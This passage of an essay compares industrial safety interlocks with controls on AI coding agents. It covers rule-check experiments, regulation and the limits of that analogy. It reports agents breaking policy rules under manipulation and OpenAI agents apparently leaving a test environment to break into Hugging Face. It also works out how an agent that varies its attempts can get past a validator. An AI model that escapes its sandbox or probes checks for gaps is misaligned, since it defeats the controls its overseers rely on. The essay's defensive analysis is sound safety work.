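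The researchers then ran the agents with the whole policy in the prompt and no added checks. On ordinary tasks, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 52% of runs. When a simulated user tried to manipulate the medical assistant, it broke at least one in 62% to 78% of runs. With the checks on, violations of these rules fell to zero by construction, as with the motor limits at the Advanced Photon Source.

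The effect on the agents' work is more informative, because a common objection to such checks is that they get in the way. Task success rose in every comparison:

| Agent and model | Success with rules in the prompt only | Success with fixed checks added |
|---|---|---|
| Airline booking, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline booking, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

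The gains for the in-car and medical assistants were statistically significant, but the airline gains could be due to chance. The medical assistant succeeded in 64% of tasks when it had general web-request tools instead of purpose-built ones, and the checks' advantage over that version could also be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks helped because the agent could learn from a refusal which rule it had broken, then try a permitted route instead of finishing with a wrong result.

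The 74% figure does not apply to coding agents, because Hong and colleagues tested agents with a fixed job and a few tools. They class Claude Code as general-purpose because it can edit any file and run any command. They also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 55 were for general-purpose agents, and none of the 55 stated checkable rules for the agent's behaviour as a whole.

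Projects' own rules suggest a lower share for coding. Dang and colleagues ended up with checking programs for 47% of the rules they took from contributor guides. Voria and colleagues found that 44% of their candidate instructions were explicit, concrete and checkable from the changed files. Both collections include many rules on style and procedure, so the share for safety rules alone could be higher or lower.

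### Rules that need judgement

OpenAI calls alignment its primary lever against misbehaviour, and one argument for that priority is that many rules can't be written as checks. Hong and colleagues found four groups among the 33 requirements that fixed checks could not enforce:

- how the agent should speak, such as staying neutral
- not making up information
- following steps in a certain order, such as asking for a customer's details before the trip's details
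- common sense, such as recognising whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation

Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can check. The airline could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This would prevent unprompted offers but also turn away a customer who writes "I want my money back". Similarly, a coding team could replace "don't delete data unless the user wants it" with a requirement that the user type the database's name before any deletion. This would block accidental deletions but also interrupt routine ones.

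Better models break fewer rules. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 52% of runs and the newer GPT-5 in 20%, although the researchers could not classify another 10% of GPT-5's runs. Both models are now old, and current ones probably do better. Training also helps with rules that nobody wrote down. Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 stated no safety rules and another 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe".

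A model's judgement need not be the only protection where a check is possible. Code can often enforce part of a rule that otherwise needs judgement. For example, it may be hard to decide whether a customer's data is out of date, but code can easily deny an agent working on the website permission to delete that data.

Once a check enforces a rule, a team has to decide whether to keep the rule in the agent's instructions. Hong and colleagues suggest that removing it might help the agent follow the remaining rules, but the length of the instruction file made little difference in McMillan's experiment. Keeping the rule lets the agent choose a permitted action the first time.

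US government advice also combines the two approaches. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers the training and testing of highly capable agents, which the agencies call super intelligence agents. One practice is to limit an agent's access to what its tasks require, and another is to give it clear instructions on the task's scope and restrictions.

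### Safety as the work of a whole organisation

The researchers who applied hazard analysis to AI companies hold that safety depends on how people, rules and equipment work together. On this view, a single gate can give people false confidence, because they treat its record as proof that the whole arrangement is safe. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, similarly treats trust as a property of the whole system, partly because a small early error can lead to serious actions many steps later.

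The eight cases offer good evidence for this view. Every change in Manji's two-week sample had a valid approval, but for many the only approval came from an agent session. The backup switch at Buncefield could pass its test and still be left unable to work. Knight Capital reviewed its controls before the deadline and found they met the rule. In each case, the record looked complete while the protection behind it was missing or weak.

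But a good gate can also protect people in an organisation that does almost everything else badly. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients from a dangerous bug that hospitals and AECL failed to recognise for years. A read-only database account blocks writes even if nobody at the company reads code reviews. The organisation matters more over time, because somebody has to keep the account read-only when a deadline approaches and a developer asks for more access.

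The organisational view is also a poor guide to what a team should fix first. Investigators can find weak communication and time pressure after almost any accident, but many companies with the same weaknesses have no accident. Replit could fix a specific fault, its shared database, without reforming the whole company.

This view is most useful for work that no gate can do. Only one of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA concerns technical limits. The others include running drills, checking that the monitors themselves work, and strengthening containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Therac-20's blown fuses would loosely fit that definition. A company that treats a blocked deletion as a near miss may find the cause before the agent tries the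 same deletion somewhere without a gate.

Qi and colleagues warn that extra safeguards can make agents less useful or more expensive, but experiments by Hong and colleagues show that they do not always do so. The effect probably depends on how often a safeguard blocks legitimate work. On its strictest setting, Parallax stopped 36% of normal actions. A validator that blocks this much gives users a strong reason to turn it off, as Fokou acknowledges.

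### Where the industrial comparison weakens

Many industrial plants have a physical safe state. For example, closing a feed valve stops a vessel from filling. Software usually has no such state. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change may leave some records in the old format and some in the new, so that a website using the database can't read either properly. Shutting down a payment service blocks correct payments as well as wrong ones. The comparison with industrial plants works best before a merge, because rejecting a pull request leaves the main branch unchanged.

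A plant's engineers can also draw up a fairly short list of hazards for a vessel, such as overpressure, overheating and leaks, whereas an agent's hazards depend on every tool and credential it can reach. Hong and colleagues' automated hazard analysis of the medical assistant, which had only eight tools, produced 5,138 candidate requirements. Many probably overlap, because a sample of 205 shrank to 77 after a model merged similar ones. Even so, a coding agent that can run any command would have a much longer list.

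Failure rates are the third difficulty. A probability of failure on demand is useful if future demands resemble past ones. A rising pressure looks much the same each time, but agents attempt harmful actions in many ways. Suppose a validator misses 1% of deletions written as plain commands and 40% of those inside scripts. If a share $s$ of all attempted deletions are inside scripts, its overall miss rate is

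$$m = (1-s)\times 0.01 + s \times 0.4$$

With $s = 0.05$, the validator misses about 3% of deletions. If a new model uses scripts more often and $s$ rises to 0.5, the validator misses about 20%, although nobody has changed it. A company would therefore have to repeat its measurements with each new model, and perhaps with each new kind of task.

Controls on coding agents also have to act more often than plant trips. The safety levels for plant trips apply to safeguards that act about once a year or less, whereas Codex's automatic approver handled 720 of every 10,000 actions. Most of those requests were harmless. But a safeguard that misses one in 100 dangerous events would fail ten times a year if it faced 1,000 of them annually, compared with about once a century if it faced one a year.

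### Agents that search for gaps

Unlike a pressure vessel fitted with a relief valve, a capable agent may look for a way around its limits. According to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Searching changes what a failure rate means. Suppose a validator misses 1.1% of harmful actions, about the share that Parallax missed, and an agent makes 50 different attempts with independent chances of success. The probability that at least one gets through is

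$$1-(1-0.011)^{50} \approx 0.42$$

A fixed check refuses the same request every time, so an agent gains nothing by repeating it but may get through by varying it. An agent that learns from each refusal may need fewer than 50 variations. The explanations that helped Hong and colleagues' agents find a permitted route could also help another agent find a gap in the check. A team can reduce this risk by stopping the agent after several refusals, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

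Security engineers can reply that they have always designed for opponents who search for weaknesses. Anderson's reference monitor was meant to withstand users who write programs to attack the computer. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies recommend disposable infrastructure, strict lists of permitted network addresses, restricted communication between agents, and having human and AI testers attack the controls before anyone relies on them.

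This reply is largely right, so controls on agents should borrow more from computer security than from reliability engineering. A team facing an agent that may search for ways around a check should ask whether any exist before asking how often the check fails. The team can investigate the first question directly. Plants still offer useful lessons on separation, testing and bypasses, because a badly maintained safeguard can let through an attack as well as an accident. But security engineering has no complete solution either, because operating systems and hosting services are too large for anyone to prove that every path is closed.

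In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any time, even mid-task.

Coding agents are more like insiders than like a vessel, because an insider has legitimate access, understands the system and can misuse a permission in ways that nobody listed. Companies already manage insider risk with methods such as separate accounts, narrow access and a second person's approval for dangerous steps. Bashi AI's agents shared Manji's account instead of having separate ones.

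Agents also differ from human insiders. Fear of dismissal or prosecution may restrain an employee, but a company can't assume that it restrains a model. A company may run hundreds of copies of one model, which can all make the same mistake, so a second copy is a poor second approver. Stopping a model mid-task helps only when the damage builds up slowly, as it did at Knight.

### Which rules cover agents and repositories

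The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to work on industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity (*AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Its guidelines are voluntary. In a paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking companies how they might identify agents and what makes agents different from other software.

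The work has continued since then without producing binding rules. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) became the second post in a blog series on agents' identity and permissions. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. Companies can narrow credentials without waiting for finished standards. NIST notes in a blog post that tightly scoped tokens are already possible, although many organisations still grant broad access. PocketOS's token for managing web domains is an example of such broad access.

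The EU Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It sets health and safety requirements for machines and for safety components sold separately. An outside body must assess certain high-risk products, including safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary.

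A machine with an AI safety function could also have fallen under the EU's AI Act. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* lists examples of such functions, including an anti-collision device and a camera system that detects people. In 2026, the EU changed both laws to reduce the overlap. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain in the meantime, because technical standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee.

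The Machinery Regulation does not cover an ordinary software repository, because the definition of machinery quoted in CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* requires linked parts, "at least one of which moves". But code that a coding agent writes for a forklift's emergency brake could become part of a product that the regulation does cover. The manufacturer would then have to show that the product meets the requirements, whoever or whatever wrote the code. That duty concerns the finished product and does not by itself require a protected branch or a second reviewer.

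ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in functional safety, the field that includes plant trips. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. A coding agent that writes the logic for a trip falls in the last group. The document is a technical report and sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC followed it with work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that contains requirements. Both cover safety functions in equipment, not ordinary business software.

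Any specific duty comes from what the software controls. A broker must maintain its credit and price limits under the Market Access Rule even if a coding agent rewrites its router, and a plant's operator remains responsible for a trip even if an agent has edited its logic. But the subscription company could remove every control from its main branch without breaking any of the rules described here.
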